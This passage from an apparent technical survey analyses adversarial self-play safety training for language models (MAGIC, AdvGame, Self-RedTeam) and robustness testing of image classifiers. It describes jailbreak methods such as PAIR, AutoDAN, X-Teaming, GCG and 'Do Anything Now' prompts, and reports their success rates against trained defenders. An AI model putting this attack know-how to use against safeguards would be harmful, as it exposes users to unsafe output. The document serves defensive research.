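MAGIC, the system by Wen and colleagues, uses a stricter solution, the subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium. The defender's replies must be optimal for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, and the attacker must do as well as it can against that defender. In the example with prompts A and B, this rules out the unsafe replies to B.

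The theorem assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other fallback reply with a reward of at least 0. Every reply the equilibrium defender might give, to any prompt, is then safe, meaning that its reward is also at least 0. For a given prompt, let M be the highest reward that any reply can earn, which is at least 0 because of the fallback. An optimal defender has an average reward of M. Since no reply earns more than M, the average can equal M only if every reply given with positive probability earns M.

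The rewards in the experiments satisfy the assumption. The harmfulness part is worth 1 and the refusal part 0.5, which gives the defender these totals.

| Reply | Harmful seed | Harmless seed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A refusal always earns at least 0.5, and the total is negative exactly when the classifier labels the reply unsafe. "Safe" therefore means safe according to that classifier, as it does in Self-RedTeam.

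The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that the defender gives a best reply to every prompt. Under that assumption, safety follows from the way the rewards are set, whatever the attacker does. A language model can't satisfy the assumption exactly while it samples from its full output distribution, because it gives every text, including unsafe replies, a nonzero probability.

Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium of this kind "generally intractable" for large language models and train towards it by alternating between the attacker and the defender. They first teach the attacker to rewrite prompts by imitating examples that use 20 known strategies. They then freeze the attacker and train the defender for 15 updates, do the reverse, and repeat. When the defender is training, the attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender tries four replies. When the attacker is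 training, it tries four prompts per seed against the frozen defender, which is used in place of the theorem's perfect defender.

With 64 seeds per batch and 200 steps, the defender trains on at most 12,800 attack prompts. The models' vocabularies hold more than 100,000 tokens, so there are over 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. The defender's replies to prompts outside training depend on how well the network generalises. It may generalise well, but that depends on the network and its training data, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

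### AdvGame's single equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues call their system AdvGame. Besides giving the players the separate rewards described earlier, it charges each of them for straying from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. If a player uses the distribution π and its reference model is π_ref, it maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the player's reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the player's own outputs. It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β, which is 0.1 in their experiments, sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

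The two models train at the same time. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge model picks the better reply to each prompt, and then the better of the two attacks. Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, measured against the reference model. Paulus and colleagues use pairwise comparisons because they find that language models compare outputs more reliably than they score them.

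The argument for a single equilibrium treats each player's policy as a table with a separate probability for every text. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave in these probabilities, so there is exactly one best set of replies to each prompt:

π*(reply | prompt) = π_ref(reply | prompt) · exp(R/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. These replies don't depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt. With the defender's replies settled, the same reasoning gives exactly one best attacker.

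The penalised attacker gives some probability to every prompt that its reference model can generate. A poor reply to any of these prompts therefore lowers the defender's expected payoff, so every Nash equilibrium is also subgame-perfect.

A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily safe. By the formula, the odds of an unsafe reply against a safe one are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. The rewards are implicit in the judge's choices, and a gap of 1 means that the judge prefers the safe reply 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 divides the odds by about 22,000. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to give the unsafe reply as the safe one, the equilibrium defender still gives the unsafe reply about 4% of the time. If the judge instead prefers the safe reply 95% of the time, the gap is about 3 and the defender almost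 never gives the unsafe reply.

The defender in this argument also knows more than a deployed one. Its best reply depends on the original seed and on whether that seed was harmful. Paulus and colleagues note that the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest. Suppose a prompt could have come from either a harmful or a harmless seed, and that wrongly answering and wrongly refusing are equally bad. Apart from the penalty, the defender should answer if most copies of the prompt come from harmless seeds and refuse otherwise. Its best reply now depends on how often the attacker turns each kind of seed into that prompt, so the step that determines the defender's replies independently of the attacker no longer works.

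### Why local means global for unrestricted policies

Treating policies as tables removes the difference between local and global equilibria. Let p(a) be the probability that the attacker sends prompt a, and q(b | a) the probability that the defender gives reply b to it. The expected reward is

V(p, q) = Σ_a p(a) · Σ_b q(b | a) · r(a, b)

If we fix one player's table, V is linear in the other's. Suppose that some defender q′, however different from q, earns more against p. The defender can mix a small share t of q′ into its current policy, giving q′ with weight t and q with weight 1 − t. By linearity,

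V(p, mixture) = V(p, q) + t · [V(p, q′) − V(p, q)]

This is higher than V(p, q) for every t above zero. If a distant policy is better, a tiny step towards it is also an improvement. The same holds for the attacker. So if neither player can gain from a small move, neither can gain from any move, and every local Nash equilibrium is global.

The two switches in Theorem 1 can then be partial. An attacker that sends a₀ in one extra attempt out of a thousand gets a thousandth of the gain from always sending it. A penalty for straying from a reference model doesn't change the conclusion, because it makes each player's objective concave, and every local maximum of a concave objective is global.

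Proving that a frozen defender is safe requires only the attacker's side of the argument. If the attacker can shift probability freely between prompts but can't gain from any small shift, no prompt has a lower average reward than the current V. This applies the earlier result for losses that are concave in the attack to a table of probabilities.

### What network weights change

The mixing step needs a policy that behaves like q′ in a fraction t of cases and like q in the rest. A developer could produce one by storing both networks and choosing between them at random, but a small change to a single network's weights usually can't reproduce the mixture.

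A toy attacker with one weight w between 0 and 2 shows the effect. It chooses among prompts A, B and C with probabilities proportional to

exp(−5w²), exp(−5(w − 1)²) and exp(−5(w − 2)²)

The defender refuses A and gets a reward of 0, answers B well and gets 1, and replies unsafely to C and gets −1.

| Weight w | Most likely prompt | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.007 |
| 1 | B | 0.98 |
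| 2 | C | −0.99 |

The attacker is trained to minimize the reward. A small increase in w from 0 makes B noticeably more likely but barely changes the probability of C, so the expected reward rises and the attacker stays at w = 0. If the attacker could set the probabilities directly, it would move 1% of its attempts to C and bring the average reward below zero. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, but changing w can only shift probability from A to C by first shifting it to B.

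At w = 0, the attacker sends C about twice in a billion attempts, so replacing the defender's unsafe reply to C with a refusal would raise its expected reward by about two billionths. No realistic test of convergence would detect an improvement that small.

### What sampling changes

Even a defender with a separate adjustable score for every reply to every prompt would learn slowly about rare prompts. Suppose it turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The slope of V in the score for reply b to prompt a is then

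p(a) · q(b | a) · [r(a, b) − R(a)]

where R(a) is the average reward on that prompt. The factor p(a) means that a prompt the attacker sends once in a million attempts gives the defender a millionth of the slope that it would if the attacker always sent it. The attacker's own slope contains the same factor, so an attack that it almost never writes has almost no influence on either player.

p(a₀) has no such role in Theorem 1, because the attacker can choose a₀ directly. During training, the attacker has to write a₀ by chance or reach it through similar prompts that also score well.

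In MAGIC's training, the attacker can stop receiving a signal. MAGIC compares the reward for each of the four attempts at a seed with the group's average, so if all four earn the same reward, the update from that seed is zero. This happens, for example, when the defender refuses every attempt and the formatting is correct. If the defender refuses all but one attack in a thousand, about 99.6% of groups contain four refusals and give the attacker no training signal. The attacker may then stop improving while effective attacks remain, which can look like an equilibrium.

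Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, and interpreted a levelling-off as evidence that the game had gradually settled into an equilibrium. But all the attackers came from the same run, so the comparison can't show that the defender has a best reply to prompts that none of those attackers would write.

### The price of an unlikely prompt

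A penalty for straying from the reference model also limits which attacks the attacker wants to use. Self-RedTeam has one, with β = 0.01 and the starting model as the reference. Its effect is easiest to calculate for an attacker that can choose any probabilities and faces a fixed defender. That attacker minimises

Σ_a p(a) · R(a) + β · Σ_a p(a) · log(p(a)/π_ref(a))

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another must not change the total. The quantity R(a) + β · log(p(a)/π_ref(a)) must therefore be the same for every prompt, which gives

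p*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(−R(a)/β) / Z

A prompt that breaks the defender earns it a reward of −1 on the theorem's scale, and the best possible reply earns 1. The formula turns this gap of 2 into a factor of exp(2/0.01) = e^200, or about 10^87, in favour of the breaking prompt. A prompt can still be unlikely enough to cancel this advantage. The table assumes that every prompt outside the breaking group earns the defender a reward of 1.

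| Probability of all breaking prompts under the reference | Share of the optimal attacker's prompts |
|---|---|
| e^−190 | 99.995% |
| e^−195 | 99.3% |
| e^−200 | 50% |
| e^−205 | 0.7% |
| e^−210 | 0.005% |

The change is abrupt. Breaking prompts with probability well above e^−200 dominate the attacker's output, while those with probability well below it hardly appear, even though they would also succeed every time.

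The first step of Theorem 1 fails for prompts below this threshold. An attacker that always sends a single prompt a incurs a penalty of β · log(1/π_ref(a)). With β = 0.01 and π_ref(a) = e^−200, the penalty is 0.01 × 200 = 2, which equals the most the attacker could gain. The penalised attacker can therefore rationally avoid the prompt, even though a hostile user, who faces no such penalty, might send it.

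An exact equilibrium would still protect the defender here. The defender's reward and penalty on a prompt both scale with how often the prompt arrives, so the prompt's frequency doesn't change the best reply. But when unsafe replies occur only on rare prompts, correcting them barely raises the expected reward. In the last row of the table, correcting all of them would raise it by less than 0.0001.

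The relevant probability is that of all the working prompts combined, because any particular long prompt is very unlikely. Liu and colleagues report that their attacks have a perplexity of about 25 under the base model, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1/25 per token, so a specific prompt of 62 tokens has a probability of about e^−200. A jailbreak with many possible wordings can still be far above the threshold, while a string of random characters that works only in one exact form may be far below it.

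The line's position depends on β and the rewards. With a reward gap of 1, which is the theorem's gap between a refusal and an unsafe reply, the line moves to e^−100. With AdvGame's β of 0.1 and a gap of 2, it would be at e^−20, or about two in a billion, although AdvGame's rewards have no fixed scale. Paulus and colleagues use the penalty partly to keep attacks close to readable text, and they limit their claims to such attacks. Wen and colleagues set β to zero in MAGIC, so the calculation doesn't apply there.

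This idealised calculation assumes an attacker that has fully optimised its probabilities against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam's attacker shares its weights with a changing defender, and a run lasts 200 steps. In practice, sampling is a much tighter limit. About 6,400 of the rewritten prompts come from harmful seeds. If the attacker's probabilities stayed constant, a type of attack with a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt would have only a 6% chance of appearing at all. Such an attack is about 80 orders of magnitude more likely than one at the e^−200 threshold.

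### Attackers that narrow and defenders that forget

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on MAGIC, draw a similar distinction between MAGIC's theorem and its training. They call the equilibrium idealised and argue that reinforcement learning on large networks instead leads to local optima, where the attacker repeats a few successful strategies and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. Each problem makes the other worse, since a defender trained against only a few strategies learns to resist only those.

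They define both problems so that a developer can measure them. For the attacker, they sort prompts into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles. The attacker's score is the entropy of its distribution over the cells, which measures how evenly it spreads its prompts, divided by the highest possible entropy. An attacker that uses all cells equally scores 1, and one that uses only six of them equally scores 0.37. They define strategy collapse as a score below a chosen threshold. For the defender, they replay attacks that succeeded at an earlier step and measure how much their average success rate has risen since.

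The defender in the earlier polynomial game forgot in the same way, and the remedy was to keep the old attack in training. Yu and colleagues likewise store successful attacks and mix some into the defender's later training. They also reward the attacker for using cells it has neglected. They present these changes as a way to steer training back towards the equilibrium, but do not prove that it gets there.

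Their store favours attacks that still work. It counts each attack's successes and failures, and both counts shrink by 10% per round so that recent results matter more. It estimates the success rate as (1 + successes)/(2 + successes + failures), and drops the attack once the estimate is below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2. A new attack starts with one success. If the defender refuses it in each of the next two rounds, the counts are 0.81 and 1.9, the estimate is 0.38 and the store drops the attack. In the polynomial game, the defender had to keep training against the distant attack even after learning to block it. A dropped attack may start to work again later, but it returns to training only if the attacker rediscovers it.

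## Image classifiers: how good the attacks found in training are

With image classifiers, researchers can directly check how close training attacks come to the worst case. The allowed changes to an image form a simple box, and the attacker can compute exact gradients instead of estimating them from samples. Researchers have also attacked the same few released networks for years, with steadily better methods.

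### Projected gradient descent and random restarts

The training attack described earlier for images is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker climbs the loss. From a random starting change y, it repeats

y ← clip(y + α · sign(∂f/∂y))

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same amount α. The clip moves any value past its limit back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues set α to 0.01 on MNIST and to 2 on CIFAR10. Seven steps on CIFAR10 can therefore move a value by 14, nearly the full width of its range from −8 to 8.

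The attack uses the signs of the slopes because the box limits each value separately. If the slopes stayed constant, the worst allowed change would move every value to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes that move in a single step. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one, so it can adjust as they change.

A PGD run can stop at a poor local maximum, so testers often run it from many random starts and keep the most damaging result. If a share q of the starting points leads to a successful attack, the chance that at least one of R runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^R. With q = 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 runs and 99% for 500. In training, Mądry and colleagues use one start per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass will use a new one.

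Restarts can matter even for a linear classifier, as Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) show in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. In their example, the input is a single number and there are two wrong classes, A and B. Moving the input right raises A's score, but never above the correct class's score, while moving it left raises B's score until B wins. With the usual loss, the attack raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently ahead, so a run that starts in the right half moves to the right-hand end and fails. One run succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time.

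The proposed remedy is to aim each run at one wrong class. For a linear classifier, every local maximum of the loss for a single wrong class is also a global maximum, so one run per wrong class always finds the worst attack. That guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks.

### The restart experiment

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues compared the local maxima of the loss in deep networks. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR10, and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starts until the loss stopped rising. They did this for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

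The paper shows the final losses as histograms and describes them as "very concentrated without any outliers". The distance between two maxima was about the expected distance between two random points in the box. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues inferred that PGD finds attacks about as good as any that a gradient method could find, so a network trained to resist PGD should resist other gradient attacks. If the local maxima of the loss are nearly equal in height, any one of them gives nearly the worst-case loss, as in the earlier games where every maximum is equally high.

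They acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. Finding none in 100,000 random starts suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one. But those starts could still span nearly the whole allowed range of each number in the image. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a box covering 99% of the allowed range for each takes up only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total volume. If only starts inside such a box led to one of these maxima, 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it.

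*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) checked this more directly by using exact verification to find the smallest change that fools a small MNIST network. A leading gradient attack found changes within 12% of that minimum. This supports the inference for a small network, but exact verification is too slow for large ones.

### Later attacks on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to break them. Gowal and colleagues did somewhat better than the original tests by tuning PGD and aiming at one class at a time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then introduced AutoAttack, which has become a standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and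 a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

| Test attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the training number of steps, one start | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack in the original paper | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack by Gowal and colleagues, 2019 | 88.21% | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |

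The released networks may differ slightly from those in the paper, so small differences between the rows mean little. On CIFAR10, the later attacks lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, still lists 44.04% as the lowest known accuracy for this network, so the 2017 inference has held up well by that standard.

The training attack did less well on MNIST. In the original paper, using more steps and 20 restarts raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%, so a single run of the training attack had missed more than a third of the errors. Similar final losses don't guarantee similar outcomes, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the network misclassifies an image. In Croce and Hein's tests, the random search, which doesn't use gradients, cut MNIST accuracy to 88.56%, while their best gradient attack cut it only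 to 90.57%.

Testers often run PGD for longer to check whether it has found the worst attack. *MemLoss* (2025) raised the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 on a CIFAR10 network, and accuracy fell only from 52.23% to 52.10%. Such a plateau is only limited evidence that PGD has found the worst attack, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off below the loss their adaptive version reaches, whichever step size they chose.

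### Masked gradients

PGD can also fail badly when a network has masked gradients, meaning that harmful attacks exist but the network's slopes don't lead to them. For example, suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value before processing it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still cross a rounding boundary and alter the output.

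*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack.

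The seven defences masked their gradients in three ways. Some included a step with no useful derivative, like the rounding above. Some added randomness, so the slope from one random draw was a poor estimate of the average. Others ran such a long chain of computations that the slopes shrank towards zero or grew without limit. In each case Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable slope, for instance by replacing the step that had no useful derivative with a smooth approximation, or averaging over many draws.

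The scale of a network's outputs alone can mask its gradients. A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the usual loss is roughly proportional to the probability of the wrong classes. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 10 higher, that probability is about 0.00005. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves every decision unchanged but reduces the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

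Croce and Hein found a network for which this had happened at almost every pixel. Their adaptive PGD with the usual loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, but AutoAttack cut it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. One of AutoAttack's versions of PGD avoids the problem by using a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are rescaled.

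AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the developers' reported figure for 48 of the 49 published deterministic networks tested. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. One network had 89.48% accuracy under one version of PGD and 0% under the other. On such a network, the weaker attack has stopped at a point that looks like a local maximum, while far more damaging attacks remain within the allowed range.

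Athalye and colleagues list several tests for masking. A single-step attack should not beat a multi-step one, and an attacker without access to the gradients should not beat one who has them. Random sampling should not find successful attacks that PGD misses. If the attacker may change pixels without limit, the success rate should reach 100%. The random search uses no gradients, so its lead over PGD on the MNIST network suggests some masking there, although PGD with better settings closed the gap.

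Masking can arise unintentionally in training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports it in some runs of TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, and advises against trusting the standard version as a baseline without a correction.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a multi-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so some developers use a single FGSM step instead. This can work well for many epochs (passes through the training data) before accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

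In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR10 network against a single-step attack with a pixel limit of 8. Within one epoch, the network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted the single-step attack, so the training loss did not show the drop.

The defender can lower its training loss either by removing harmful attacks or by keeping the attacker from finding them. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), catastrophic overfitting is the second case, in which the network learns to mask its gradients from the single-step attack.

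A toy loss with one pixel value shows how a single-step attack can miss the peak. Let the change y lie between −8 and 8, and let the loss be 1 − cos(πy/4), which has a peak of 2 at y = 4 and falls back to 0 at y = 8. At y = 1 the loss increases with y, so an attacker who starts there moves right. A full step of 8, clipped at the limit, jumps over the peak and lands at y = 8, where the loss is 0. An attacker who takes steps of 2 moves to 3, then alternates between 5 and 3, and the loss is 1.71 at both points.

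Pan measured a similar loss of guidance in the real network using the cosine of the angle between the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 and accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, because the training attack had become harmless and the network was in effect training on unaltered images.

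Further training did not restore robustness. Pan moved gradually from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along these paths the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore had almost no slope that the defender could follow back to the robust weights. The shortfall ε had become too large for the earlier theorem on imperfect attacks to give a useful guarantee.

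A slightly stronger test attack would not have revealed the collapse. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, while the ten-step attack broke the network almost completely. The cosine declined over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, which was a warning, but measurements taken once per epoch were too infrequent to show it.

*SORA* (2026) notes that such collapses are more common with single-step attacks but also occur with multi-step ones. It surveys remedies including random starting points, penalties on abnormal attacks and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. He applies this to a single-step method with extra terms that keep the averaged weights robust. Two of four CIFAR10 runs of that method collapsed without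 the reset, and none of four did with it. With the reset, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights.

Four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also depends on the ten-step attack used for monitoring. In one collapsed run, validation accuracy under that attack stayed high even though the network had lost its robustness on the test images.

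### Lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss

A developer can measure a frozen defender from two sides. Any attack y that someone finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst attack does at least as much harm. The most informative lower bound comes from a best-response attack, meaning one that the tester optimises from scratch against the frozen defender. A verifier, which reasons about all allowed changes at once, supplies an upper bound U(x):

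f(x, y) ≤ phi(x) ≤ U(x)

The order is reversed for accuracy. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the correct answer, is a lower bound.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest verification method, starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and computes the lowest and highest possible output of each layer in turn. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. This guarantee covers every local maximum within the allowed changes, including those that no gradient attack would find.

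These intervals are often too wide. Suppose two units both output y, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. The errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe. More precise verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one. They can give an exact answer, but the time they need may grow exponentially with network size.

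Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for CIFAR10 networks when each pixel can change by at most 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. They trained one network to have a low loss under PGD and a low interval bound, guided by a second network with the same architecture that was trained only against PGD.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Survives AutoAttack | Certified |
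|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and interval bounds | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| PGD only | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |

The first network's true robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 65.20% and 68.38%. AutoAttack missed successful attacks on at most 3.18% of the images, which is strong evidence that the attacks are close to the worst case for this network.

The same measurement gives very little information about the second network. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the proven range runs from about 0% to 72.41%. The second network may well be the more robust of the two despite the missing certificates, but the only evidence for this is the failure of known attacks.

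The choice of verifier also affects how many images are left undecided. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that, of 200 CIFAR10 images tested on one network, 51% survived PGD, while one verifier certified 50% and another 49%. The better verifier therefore left only two images undecided. The network had also been trained to make certification easier, which sharply reduced its ordinary accuracy, to 54%.

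At the larger limit of 8, the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from a specialised architecture. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest attack known for each. Its top figure is 73.71%, from a much larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much AutoAttack misses.

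AutoAttack sometimes misses many adversarial examples. RobustBench lists one network that kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once testers added attacks built on a related network. An attack adapted to the defence lowered another network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The leaderboard gives no certified accuracy for the network at 73.71%, so the evidence for its robustness is that attacks have failed so far.

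## Trained defenders against attackers they did not train with

The papers on language-model self-play report how often particular attackers succeed against a defender. Each result is a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss, and none of the papers proves an upper bound. The most informative attackers are those that took no part in training.

### Self-RedTeam's results

Liu and colleagues applied Self-RedTeam to five models: Qwen2.5 in three sizes (3, 7 and 14 billion weights), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and a version of that Llama model without its safety training. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion weights, classified prompts and replies during training. Each 200-step run took about two to four hours on four GPUs.

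By the end of training, nearly 100% of the defender's replies to training attacks were harmless. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that training had moved towards the safe equilibrium in their theorem.

They then tested the three Qwen models against attack methods not used in training. In PAIR, a language model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. AutoDAN evolves a population of readable prompts by selecting, combining and mutating them. X-Teaming splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions asked over several turns. The table gives attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training.

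| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every rate fell, but none came close to zero. The X-Teaming test used only 50 harmful requests, with ten attack plans for each. The 7B model's improvement was therefore from 44 requests to 40, and the 14B model's was from 38 to 33. Differences this small could be due to chance. The 3B model's drop, from 44 to 31, is less likely to be due to chance.

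Different judges scored these attacks, so some of the gap between training and testing could come from differences in what the judges classify as harmful. This is unlikely to be the main reason, given a further test on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that includes harmful requests disguised with tactics real users had tried on chatbots. On these disguised requests, the 7B model's rate of harmful replies fell from 86.4% to 48.9%, with WildGuard again as the judge. The seed prompts for training were undisguised requests from the same collection, so the defender had trained on similar topics but not on these disguises. On undisguised harmful requests from another test set, the defender's rate was 0.2%.

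Two other groups attacked the released 7B defender with PAIR.

| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam defender | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |

The groups used different judges and attack settings, so their absolute rates are not directly comparable. The relative improvement also varies by more than a factor of two, even though the groups tested the same defender against an attack of the same name. A developer who quotes one attack success rate should therefore also state how long the attacker searched and which judge scored the replies.

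### MAGIC's results

To see how far the skills of MAGIC's attacker carried over, Wen and colleagues had it rewrite each of 600 undisguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak once. They compared this attacker with the untrained 7B Qwen model in the same role.

| Attacker | Success against original Qwen 7B | Success against MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 37.3% | 10.5% |
| MAGIC's attacker | 58.0% | 9.0% |

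Training made the attacker much more effective against the original model and against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models. Against the defender it trained with, it did no better than an untrained attacker. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the defender's long practice against that attacker's style of rewriting. The 9.0% success rate was therefore measured on attacks that the defender is likely to resist best.

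The tests against outside attacks used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and three further attack methods. GCG uses the defender's gradients to find a string of tokens, often unreadable, that makes the request succeed. TAP works like PAIR but explores several revisions at once and drops the weakest. AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of strategies as it attacks. The table gives attack success rates for the 7B model.

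| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undisguised request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC's defender does better than Self-RedTeam's in every row, but AutoDAN-Turbo still breaks it on more than half of the requests. The 14B model improved more against this attack, whose success rate fell from 79.1% to 30.3%. For the Llama model, the rate fell from 59.7% to 26.6%. The attackers had modest budgets, with three rounds of revision for PAIR and TAP and 50 steps for GCG. Attackers with larger budgets would probably succeed more often.

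The defenders improved much less against multi-turn attacks. Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming on 158 requests, with ten strategies for each. At least one strategy succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original 7B model, 85.4% against MAGIC's defender and 89.9% against Self-RedTeam's. Across all 1,580 attempts, the success rate fell from 50.7% against the original model to 43.0% against MAGIC's defender, but was almost unchanged, at 50.4%, against Self-RedTeam's.

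### Fixed and changing attackers

If co-training works because the attacker keeps changing, a defender trained without such an attacker should be weaker. Liu and colleagues tested this with a "defender-only" version, trained on requests that no attacker had rewritten. Both versions in the table also trained on examples of ordinary helpful answers.

| Model and test | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
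| Qwen 14B, disguised WildJailbreak requests | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 14B, disguised HarmBench requests | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 7B, disguised WildJailbreak requests | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 7B, disguised HarmBench requests | 15.9% | 16.1% |

Self-play helped the larger model on both tests and the smaller one on WildJailbreak only. The defender-only runs had quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness on their own training prompts, so training performance was a poor predictor of performance on other prompts.

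The self-play defender trains on disguised prompts and on about 50% more samples than the defender-only version, which trains on no disguised prompts. This comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of an attacker that adapts from the benefit of training on any disguised prompts at all.

Two other experiments kept an attacker that rewrites prompts but stopped it from improving. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues taught the fixed attacker only to write in the correct format. Using it in place of a fully trained attacker raised the success rate of attacks on the defender from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to act as if it had no restrictions. On HarmBench the difference was small, 4.7% against 5.1%.

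Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite for safety. Their 7B defender trained against a frozen attacker had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak (12.7%) than the one trained with full MAGIC (19.8%). But it was less helpful, answering 81.2% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the full MAGIC defender. A defender trained without an attacker had an attack success rate of 2.4% on WildJailbreak, but it answered only about half of the harmless requests written to look like attacks.

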